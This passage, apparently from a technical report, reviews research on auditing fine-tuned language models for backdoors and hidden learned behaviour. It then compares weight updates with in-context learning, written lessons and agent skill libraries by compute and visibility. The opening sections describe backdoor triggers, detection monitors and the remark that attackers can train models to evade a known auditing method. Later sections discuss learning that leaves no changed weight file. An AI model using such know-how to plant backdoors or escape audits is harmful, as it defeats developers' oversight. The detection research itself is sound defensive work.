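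Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as answering dangerous requests, that the model shows only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The monitor flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered answers in eight of nine set-ups, with under 1% false alarms. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they blame on the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in ordinary traffic. The monitor was less consistent on models that developers had trained to forget a subject, recognising between 36 and 95% of the answers on that subject.

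The monitor needs real inputs to show what the directions mean. To audit three public models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each and had another model summarise the ones that lined up most strongly with each direction. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two had one or two each. Qwen also used emoji in half its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. This kind of audit can only find behaviours that appear in the conversations, so it will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

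Some researchers classify adapters from their weights alone, without using conversations, which makes it practical to screen thousands of shared files. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 statistics and correctly sorted all their test adapters for three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly with simple measures of how much the weights had changed. Perfect scores on a test collection don't guarantee that these methods will catch an attacker who works differently. The methods also label adapters only as "suspect" or "clean", so the auditor still has to work out what the backdoor does.

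Activations have given the most readable results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to hide a secret word in a game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences.

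Minder's team fed 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, to each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then translated the difference into its nearest words, of which 20 to 80% were relevant to the training subject. They also amplified the difference and added it back into the fine-tuned model while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked one model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave advice on growth stocks.

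To test how useful these clues were, the team gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five test questions, the agent got the broad subject right for 91% of the models, while an agent without the clues managed 39% even with 50 questions. Both did worse on details, with the first agent earning a high grade for 30% of the models and the second for 1%. The agent with the clues identified the love of cats without asking any questions, although an inspector could not have detected it by reading the training data.

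For the freight company's adapter, an agent like this would probably identify shipping and container bookings, but it might well miss the rule that the port code goes before the date.

A later method, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the difference in ordinary language rather than as a list of words. It named the secret word for most of the models tested on the same kind of game.

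The trace is probably so clear because the training is narrow. If all the examples concern one subject, a model can do better on them by favouring that subject whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing this bias from three small models. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

More varied training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did when the team mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding a tenth as much web text reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. The models generally still learned the false facts, although one learned them noticeably less well. For the freight company, an equal mix would double the training time from four minutes to eight. The company might do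 this for good reasons, such as keeping the model's other abilities intact.

The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder's team concludes that narrowly trained test models are poor stand-ins for models trained for real use, which seriously limits this method for auditing normal product updates. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a harder case, an auditing exercise with 52 hidden biases in which some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

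Backdoors are even harder to detect because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their best method takes the main directions of the weight change and estimates which words each one would make the model more likely to produce. In 11 of 12 set-ups, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among its top ten. But they knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to spot it in a list. Every method also failed in at least one case, and an attacker who knows which method an auditor uses can train the model to evade it.

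Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that earlier comparisons lacked. For each backdoor, they trained a second, harmless model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weight change for the trigger, and it ranked the trigger just as highly in the harmless model. The method had found a phrase that the fine-tune trained the model to recognize. An auditor would still have to enter the phrase to find out whether it makes the model do anything unusual.

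## Learning to translate a language from a grammar book in the prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in ways an inspector can find, but learning from a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. To study this kind of learning, researchers need a skill that the model can't already have picked up in training, such as translating a very rare language. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, in Indonesian Papua, and almost no presence on the web, but the linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page reference grammar of it in 2022.

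### The Kalamang test

In 2023, Visser, Garrett Tanzer and others turned this material into a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets the grammar, a word list and about 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and must translate new sentences in both directions. The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

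Tanzer provided the human baseline himself. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, consulting the sentence pairs and the internet. He scored 57.0 translating from English into Kalamang. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model whose context window was too small for the whole book scored 45.8.

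In February 2024 Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire grammar in its prompt and scored 59.1. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's claim that the model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person with the same materials. It also quotes a sceptic, who pointed out that only about 200 people could judge the translations.

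The human baseline is modest, because Tanzer was a diligent beginner, not a fluent speaker. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) add in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that each test had only 50 short, easy sentences and that Tanzer could learn from them as he went. In Google's study, he also rated his own translations alongside the model's. Gemini's chrF score for translation into Kalamang was two points higher than Tanzer's, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models fell short of the human. They may be referring to other measures or to translation into English.

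The models' ability to translate Kalamang clearly came mostly from the prompt. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, compared six models with and without the book. When translating into Kalamang, they scored between 6 and 20 without the book and between 48 and 54 with half of it. MiniMax suspected that the other models had been trained on some Kalamang, because its own model had the lowest score without the book. But even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest score without the book, gained 33 points from half of it.

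### Rules or examples?

A grammar book explains the rules and gives example sentences with translations, and a model could learn from either. Aycock's team separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro. They merged the tests into one set of 100 sentences and scored the translations with chrF++, a stricter version of chrF that also considers word order.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
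|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up four-fifths of the book, yet the model did much worse with them alone than with the examples alone. When translating into English, it did as well with the examples as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the team laid the examples out neatly with a word-by-word gloss. Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to vocabulary. Scores rose with the share of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond the words they contained. This result comes from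 a regression over a fairly small number of prompts, so it could have missed a small effect.

One type of short prompt did better than the book. For each word in the sentence to be translated, the team's software looked up five examples with similar wording. The resulting prompts averaged 800 words, less than 1% of the length of the book, and scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang.

Shaw's team found similar results for Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa. Native speakers helped judge the translations, which answers part of the sceptic's objection. Sentence pairs were again the most useful material, while the grammar alone helped but was not enough. The models were better at conveying meaning than at writing natural Kanuri. Shaw and colleagues also cite a test of GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, in which the model did better on 13 of them with a dictionary and examples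 than with the full grammar book.

Models may still be able to follow grammatical rules. Petty's team tested this by inventing pairs of languages and giving the model the complete rules but no sample translations. One rule might change a verb followed by its object in the first language into an object followed by its verb in the second, while other rules match individual words. These languages could not have been in any model's training data, and each sentence had a known translation, so the team could require an exact match.

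GPT-5 was almost perfect with small grammars and short sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, roughly what Petty and colleagues think a human language needs. It also dropped noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order made hardly any difference, but verb endings that have to agree with the subject caused more trouble, as did less common scripts. The most frequent errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, inventing a word and leaving a word untranslated.

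These results are compatible with Aycock's if models can apply rules but lose track of them in a book-length grammar. GPT-5 is also much newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which may explain part of the difference. Petty's team found that overlap measures in the same family as chrF strongly overestimated how often a translation was right, so the Kalamang scores probably overstate the models' ability too.

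### The same sentences in the weights

Aycock's team also trained the Kalamang examples into a model's weights by fine-tuning NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's 1,200 or so sentence pairs. This took an hour on one GPU. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but only 28.6 into English, against Gemini's 34.4.

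A second comparison used Llama-3.1-8B with a rank-16 adapter, the same kind of fine-tune as the freight company's. With nothing in its prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 18.5 translating into Kalamang and 23.0 into English. The chat version of Llama, without the adapter, scored 7.3 and 22.9 with the same sentences in its prompt, and 20.3 and 24.7 when the sentences came with glosses. Both methods produced similar and rather poor translators, but the chat model needed the sentences in its prompt every time, while the fine-tuned model needed an adapter file.

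Other researchers now use Kalamang to test ways for a model to use a book without keeping it in the prompt. *SIEVE* (2026) tries to teach a model from about 50,000 tokens of the material by updating its weights, and *Cartridges* (2025) trains a key-value cache on the material.

### When more text stops helping

A model may not make good use of a whole book even when the book fits in its context window. In MiniMax's tests, adding the second half of the grammar to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for translation into Kalamang by four points but did not raise the score of MiniMax's own model. On a 100-point measure of translation into English, another model, Qwen-Long, scored 30 without the book, 53 with half of it and 32 with all of it.

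*MiniMax-01* also reports results on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 96% at 4,000 tokens to 85% at a million. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 96% to 71% at 512,000 tokens, while MiniMax's model still scored 91% at a million. Meta advertised a context window of up to ten million tokens for Llama 4, but The Decoder reported that in practice the model ignored too much of a long text to be useful. All these models are now old, and their successors may well do better.

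Some researchers argue that the route itself has limits, however well a model reads. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, consider tasks that combine concepts in pairs. Suppose a frozen model can look up the answer for any pair it has an example of, but on other pairs its accuracy can't exceed some cap *c*. To reach an overall accuracy *t*, it needs examples of at least this share of all pairs:

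(*t* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With a cap of 60% and a target of 90%, the share is three-quarters, or about 3,700 examples for the 4,950 pairs that 100 concepts form. A model that trains on the examples might need far fewer if the rule for combining concepts is simple.

The argument depends entirely on the cap. Xu and colleagues accept that the disadvantage disappears if the model can work out the rule from its context and reach the target that way. They haven't compared the two routes on a leading model with equal compute. Petty's experiment suggests that the cap could be high for a small set of rules and much lower for a large one, but it gave the model the rules themselves, while Xu's argument is about examples.

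### Two times ten to the sixteen operations

The full-book prompt in MiniMax's test was about 133,000 tokens, and the Kanuri grammar is more than 300,000. A model with 8 billion parameters would use about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read a grammar of 250,000 tokens, by the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁵).

But for a text this long, most of the cost is in attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. This is the second term in Kaplan and colleagues' count. If the model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention takes

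2 × 32 × 250,000 × 4,096 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token,

or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for the whole book. The total is about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the compute for the freight company's adapter. A chip running at the speed assumed for that adapter would finish in about 50 seconds, at a cost of around 4 cents.

While the model reads, it fills its key-value cache. For each token, every layer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant this one is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Suppose each layer has eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of size 128, and each number takes up 2 bytes. The cache then needs

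2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For 250,000 tokens that is 33 GB, twice as much as the model's 16 GB of weights. The book as plain text is only about a megabyte.

With the cache, a translation of 20 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to read the book. Without it, the model has to read the book again for each request. Aycock's 100 test sentences would then take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 20 times as much as the freight company's adapter.

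A weight update can take less compute than reading the book even once. Aycock's Llama adapter was trained on about 15,600 words of sentence pairs, repeated five times. At a guess of two tokens per word, the training took about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the compute for one reading of the book.

### After the session

When the session ends, the server can reuse the 33 GB. The user keeps the book and any saved translations, but the model retains none of the Kalamang it learned.

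If the provider's logs include the prompt, an auditor with permission to read them can see the exact text the model learned from, but not how much it learned. To find that out, the auditor would have to look at the translations or give the model the same book and test it.

A provider can also keep the key-value cache for a while and reuse it for the next prompt with the same opening text. The cache is the nearest thing to an artifact that in-context learning produces, since anyone with a copy of it and the same weights could carry on translating. Each entry depends on all the text before it, so a change to the first line of the prompt makes the rest of the cache useless. A new version of the model also makes the cache useless. Storing 33 GB for one book is worthwhile only if more requests are likely soon. If the provider deletes the cache, the model has to process the whole book again in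 the next session.

A cloud host could record 50 seconds of intense activity and a jump in memory use, but any other prompt of the same length would produce much the same readings. The weights don't change, so neither a hash of them nor a query from another account would reveal the learning.

### A weight change that no computer makes

There is a mathematical sense in which the book does change the weights. In each layer, attention gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. Take one token in the user's question. Let *a* be the output of attention for that token without the book, and *a*_C the output with it. In normal use, the computer calculates W*a*_C. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a model without the book would get the same result if its matrix were W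 + ΔW, where

ΔW = W(*a*_C − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives W(*a*_C − *a*), because *a*ᵀ*a* cancels ‖*a*‖². Adding the original matrix's output, W*a*, gives W*a*_C. ΔW is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any update that gives this result.

The result needs few assumptions, though the vector *a* can't be zero. The simple formula covers only a single layer without a shortcut, which is a connection that carries the layer's input past it. A longer version handles shortcuts and many layers by adding a second correction. Dherin and colleagues checked it on small models trained for linear regression (fitting straight-line relationships), and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

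*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs of current language models and tested it on Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With the altered weights and no prompt, the model gave almost the same probabilities for each next token as the original did with the prompt. The main example was a one-sentence request for a weather forecast on Mars, which is much shorter than a grammar book.

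An inspector would still find no changed file. Dherin's team stresses that the hardware never carries out the update, which is only another way of describing the same result. The update also depends on *a*, so every token in the question needs its own ΔW, and no single matrix exactly represents the book. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate the changes for each token the model wrote, after running the model on the full context in the ordinary way.

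The equivalence also holds for any prompt, including nonsense, and for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence by itself that a model has learned anything. Dherin's regression experiments provide better evidence. In them, the implied updates reduced the error about as well as real fine-tuning on the same examples and changed the weights in a similar direction. In a simplified model with specially chosen weights, the implied update is exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard training method.

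Someone could still try to turn the book into a lasting change to the weights. Dherin's team calculated the updates for a sample of up to 100 questions and fitted to them one fixed matrix, which they call a thought patch. The larger the sample, the better the patch worked on new questions, but they tested this only on a one-layer regression model. If it worked for a grammar book and a large language model, an operator could save the patch and translate without the book. This would be an ordinary weight update, and the new weight file would no longer match the approved hash.

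## The same mathematics practised with and without weight updates

A model needed a grammar written by a linguist to learn Kalamang, but it can practise mathematics by attempting problems and finding out which answers were right. Developers usually train the model on these attempts with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a model whose weights stay frozen. The model writes lessons from its attempts and reads them before the next problem.

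### From a score to a written lesson

The method they adapted is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt earns a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

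Suppose two of five attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The weight update then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. A cap on each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the weights from moving too far. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to judge how well an attempt is going. GRPO avoids this extra training by using the group's average reward instead.

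If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantage is also one number for a whole attempt, so it can't identify the step where the reasoning went wrong.

The training-free version begins the same way, except that the prompt includes a list of lessons, which is empty at first. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the model is given the correct answer and summarises each attempt step by step. It then compares the summaries, explains why some attempts succeeded and proposes changes to the list. After a batch of problems, the model reviews all the proposals and adds, rewrites, merges or deletes lessons. The next round of attempts uses the new list.

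Under the instructions, each lesson should be a general strategy of at most 32 words, but several of the published lessons are longer. One is to check that the solution to a geometry problem lies on the line segment itself and not on its extension. Cai and colleagues illustrate this lesson with a problem about two rectangles and a circle. Without the lessons, the model placed one rectangle the wrong way up and answered 106.9. With them, it got the positions right, reached an equation with the solutions 294 and 104, and rejected 294 because the segment was only 107 long, which left the correct answer of 104.

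### What $18 bought

The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a large Chinese model that newer ones have since overtaken. It went through a set of 100 practice problems three times, attempting each problem five times per pass, for a total of 1,500 rollouts. This took under six hours, cost about $18 at DeepSeek's prices, and left the model with 48 lessons.

The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The model could write and run Python code. With the lessons in its prompt, its score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 ones. These are averages over 32 attempts at each problem, so the gains amount to about 26 and 52 extra correct answers out of 960. Repeating the attempts reduces the effect of luck, but each test has only 30 different problems, and a few that happened to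 suit the lessons could account for much of the gain.

Access to Python helped far more than the lessons did. Without Python, the same model scored 68.6% on one test and 52.9% on the other, so access added 11 and 15 points. The lessons without Python added 4.0 and 1.1 points.

The practice seems to matter. When the model wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems, its scores fell slightly, to 79.8% and 67.3%. With one attempt per problem instead of five, it could not compare attempts and reached only 80.4% and 69.3%.

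The method also needed the answer key. In another variant, the model judged its own attempts by comparing them with each other, and it scored 80.7% and 68.9%. Cai and colleagues present this as a sign that the method can work where nobody knows the right answers. But on the 2025 test the gain fell from 5.4 points to 1.0, which is weak evidence for that claim.

### A fairer comparison

The paper compares the $18 with reinforcement-learning projects that cost $10,000 or more and ended with lower scores. But those projects trained a much smaller and weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the difference in scores existed before DeepSeek's model learned any lessons. It already scored 80.0% on the 2024 problems, while ReTool, the best of the trained models on that test, reached 67.0%.

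The paper's results for smaller models allow a better comparison. All the models in this table could run Python.

| Starting model | Way of learning | Approximate cost | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lessons | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lessons | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Lessons | $3 | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 |
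| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight updates (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight updates (AFM) | $10,000 | 29.6 → 66.7 | 23.1 → 59.8 |

From almost the same starting point on the 2024 problems, the lessons added 4.4 points and ReTool's weight updates added 37.4. The lessons cost about 90 cents per point, compared with $270 for the weight updates. Nothing in the paper suggests that a longer list of lessons would add the other 33 points, so a developer can't assume those points are available at the lower price.

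The two 32-billion-parameter models are also from different generations, and Qwen3 ran with its "thinking" mode off. ReTool trained with PPO, so the comparison isn't a test of GRPO with and without its weight update either.

As a side effect, the weight updates lowered the model's score on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites. ReTool's model scored 18.3%, compared with 31.9% for the untrained Qwen2.5-32B. A frozen model can't lose other abilities this way, because an operator can replace the mathematics lessons with ones about web search. With lessons from 100 practice searches, DeepSeek's model improved from 63.2% to 67.8% on the same test.

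The method appeared to make another model, QwQ-32B, worse at web search, lowering its score from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model must already be capable to benefit from its own lessons. That may be true, but the test had only 51 questions, and QwQ went from 14 correct answers to 13. When it had three tries at each question, the number it got right at least once rose from 22 to 23.

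### Both footprints in FLOP

The lesson-writing run consumed 38 million input tokens and produced 6.6 million output tokens. Assume that the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, the published figure for DeepSeek's V3 design. At 2N FLOP per token, leaving out the extra cost of attention, the output alone took

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (6.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Processing all the input from scratch would bring the total to 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The actual figure is probably nearer the lower end, because the server had already processed most of the input and stored the results in its key-value cache. Even so, this "training-free" run used at least five times as much compute as the freight company's fine-tune, which did change weights.

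*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the usual 10N FLOP per generated token for GRPO, which covers both the attempt and the update. An ordinary GRPO run on the same model with DeepSeek's 6.6 million output tokens would have taken about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is within the range for the lessons. The weight update multiplies the compute per token by five, but writing lessons involves a lot of reading that GRPO doesn't need.

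So the big saving comes from needing fewer attempts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, report that recent GRPO projects typically use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Cai and colleagues don't give a token count for ReTool, so any estimate has to rest on guesses. With 300,000 rollouts of 8,000 tokens each, a 32-billion-parameter model would need

10 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

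Estimating compute from chip time gives a higher figure. When Cai and colleagues repeated ReTool's training, it took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At an effective 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, that is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. This speed is a quarter of the one assumed for the freight company's fine-tune, because generating text is slow. ReTool's critic would account for some of the difference between the two estimates. By either estimate, the weight updates took hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as the lessons, but were still far below the legal thresholds for training compute.

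Reinforcement learning doesn't always take this much compute. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% on a test of programming problems after about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of GRPO training, roughly the compute DeepSeek's model used to write 48 lessons.

Cai and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's model with its list of lessons costs about 2 cents a problem, compared with half a cent for ReTool's smaller model on rented chips that are always busy. At those prices, the savings would cover the $10,000 of training after about 670,000 problems.

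A 20,000 GPU-hour training run occupies 64 chips for 13 days, and a cloud host would have a rental record of it. It produces a new weight file of about 64 gigabytes. The run without weight updates produces a text file of lessons, perhaps 10 or 20 kilobytes, and DeepSeek would have received six hours of ordinary requests. Anyone reading those requests would recognise the method at once, because the prompts ask the model to extract lessons from its successes and failures. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so an operator with enough chips could do the same thing on its own machines without sending requests to anyone.

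### One model, two ways of learning

Agrawal's team ran both kinds of learning on the same model, Qwen3 8B. Their method, GEPA, rewrites the instructions in a system's prompt. The model tries a few tasks, then reads a record of its attempts along with written feedback and proposes better instructions. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. GEPA keeps any version that is the best on at least one task, because even a version with a poor average may contain an idea worth developing.

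GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each kind of task, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | No learning (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
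| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Answering without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |

The rewritten prompts scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks. The exception was AIME, where GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA gained 4.7. Each system answered the 30 problems five times, so GRPO produced 16 more correct answers than the unchanged model and GEPA produced seven more.

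The model's context window of 16,384 tokens sets an upper limit on the compute for AIME. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter, which lowers its total compute from 10N to about 8N FLOP per token. If every rollout had filled the window, GRPO would have used 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and GEPA about 5 × 10¹⁷, plus a little for the rewriting. On that assumption, GRPO produced a bit more than twice the improvement with about 50 times the compute.

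GEPA's big wins came on the two document-search tasks, where its feedback named the documents the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. Agrawal and colleagues regard this richer feedback as the point of their method, since language can carry more information than a number. But it means the experiment compares two kinds of feedback as well as two places to store a skill. Using LoRA probably didn't hold GRPO back much, because a separate test with full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

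The instructions developed for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, from 53.0% to 62.0%. Plain-language instructions can be copied from one company's model to another's, leaving no trace in either model's weights, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained on.

### Where lessons help most

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but longer comparison, using physics puzzles instead of mathematics. The model must place a ball in a simulated scene so that it sets off the right chain of collisions, and it can run experiments before committing to a placement. A frozen Qwen-2.5-3B practised on about 50 versions of each puzzle and built a bank of useful strategies and common mistakes. The team trained another copy with GRPO.

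After one pass through the practice puzzles, the frozen model with its skill bank solved 23.3% of new versions of one puzzle and 12.0% of another, compared with 20% and 6% for GRPO. The lead is slim, since with 50 test puzzles, 12% is six solved and 6% is three. Chandra and colleagues also matched the number of practice puzzles, not attempts, so GRPO made four attempts at each puzzle, or 200 in all.

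GRPO then kept improving, and by the fifth pass it solved every test version of the first puzzle. On the second puzzle it peaked at 56% and then declined, but a copy trained with the skill bank in its prompt reached 100%. The two ways of learning can evidently work together, at least on this puzzle.

Those five passes involved 1,000 attempts of at most 4,096 tokens each, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 10N per token, not counting the prompts. This is close to the compute used for the freight company's fine-tune, and the training ran on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip. So although weight updates clearly outperformed the lessons here, they were not much easier for a cloud host to notice.

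Stronger models gained far more from a skill bank. On the hardest puzzle, in which a catapult has to throw a ball into a basket, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of test versions when it could experiment but had no skills from earlier puzzles, and 83% with a frozen skill bank. On another hard puzzle it improved from 20% to 96%. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra had less room to improve, but still rose from 92% to 100% on the first puzzle and from 56% to 76% on the second. There is no GRPO result for either model to compare with these.

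The contents of the bank help to explain the size of the gains. One entry records roughly where to drop the ball on the catapult's arm and how far the landing point moves when the height changes. Nobody could know that without trying the simulator, and it takes two sentences to write down. But the bank has to fit the puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 50.0% with the right bank, 12.0% with none, and 9.3% with well-written skills from the wrong puzzle.

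In competition mathematics, by contrast, a model like DeepSeek's has already seen most of the techniques and mainly needs to apply them reliably. In these experiments, written lessons and GEPA's prompts added between one and ten points on AIME, while weight updates added between 10 and 37. The ten-point gain came when Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA directly on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the others were all below six. Lessons and prompts, the less visible route, therefore usually produced a small improvement in a skill that takes long practice, but added as much as 76 points where the model lacked a few facts that it could find and record itself.

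## Agents that keep notes and a library of skills

The skill bank that helped Claude with the physics puzzles resembles a much earlier one, built for an agent that played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into tools. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote small programs to control the player, and the agent kept the ones that worked. The agent used GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary online service, so the model's weights never changed.

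### Programs that worked

The agent, Voyager, works in a loop. GPT-4 proposes a task based on what the player is carrying, what is nearby, and which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. It writes a program for the task, and the game runs it. If the program crashes or the player runs out of planks, the error message goes into the next prompt and GPT-4 revises the code. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggests what to change. Voyager adds successful programs to the library. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task.

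The library stores each program with an embedding of its description, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. For a new task, the agent looks up the five programs whose descriptions best match its current plan and puts them in GPT-4's prompt. New programs can build on old ones, so the library can grow from simple actions to complicated ones. A run lasted 160 rounds of prompting and every program took at least one, so its library held at most 160 programs, or perhaps a few hundred kilobytes of code.

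In those 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as other agents. To find out which parts mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the check for success cut it by 73%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 writing the code, the agent found less than a fifth as many. Without the library, the agent made wooden and stone tools about as quickly as before, but its progress later levelled off. It took 29 rounds to make an iron tool, compared with 21 for the full system, and never made a diamond one, which the full system did in one run out of three.

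Wang's team then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. They also gave the library to a version they had built on GPT-4 of AutoGPT, a popular agent program at the time.

| Agent | Library | Successes in 12 attempts | Rounds needed, by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | None | 0 | – |
| AutoGPT | Voyager's | 4 | 30 to 39 |
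| Voyager | None | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| Voyager | Its own | 12 | 18 to 21 |

The library clearly helped in other worlds and when given to another agent. But Voyager without the library still did far better than AutoGPT with it. GPT-4 already knew a good deal about Minecraft from its training, and the loop of trying, checking and revising let Voyager use that knowledge, so the library mainly saved time on these tasks.

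### Lessons in plain language

Many later systems store written advice instead of code. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for agents that operate websites and fix software. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a few sentences of advice. Before the next task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the system prompt.

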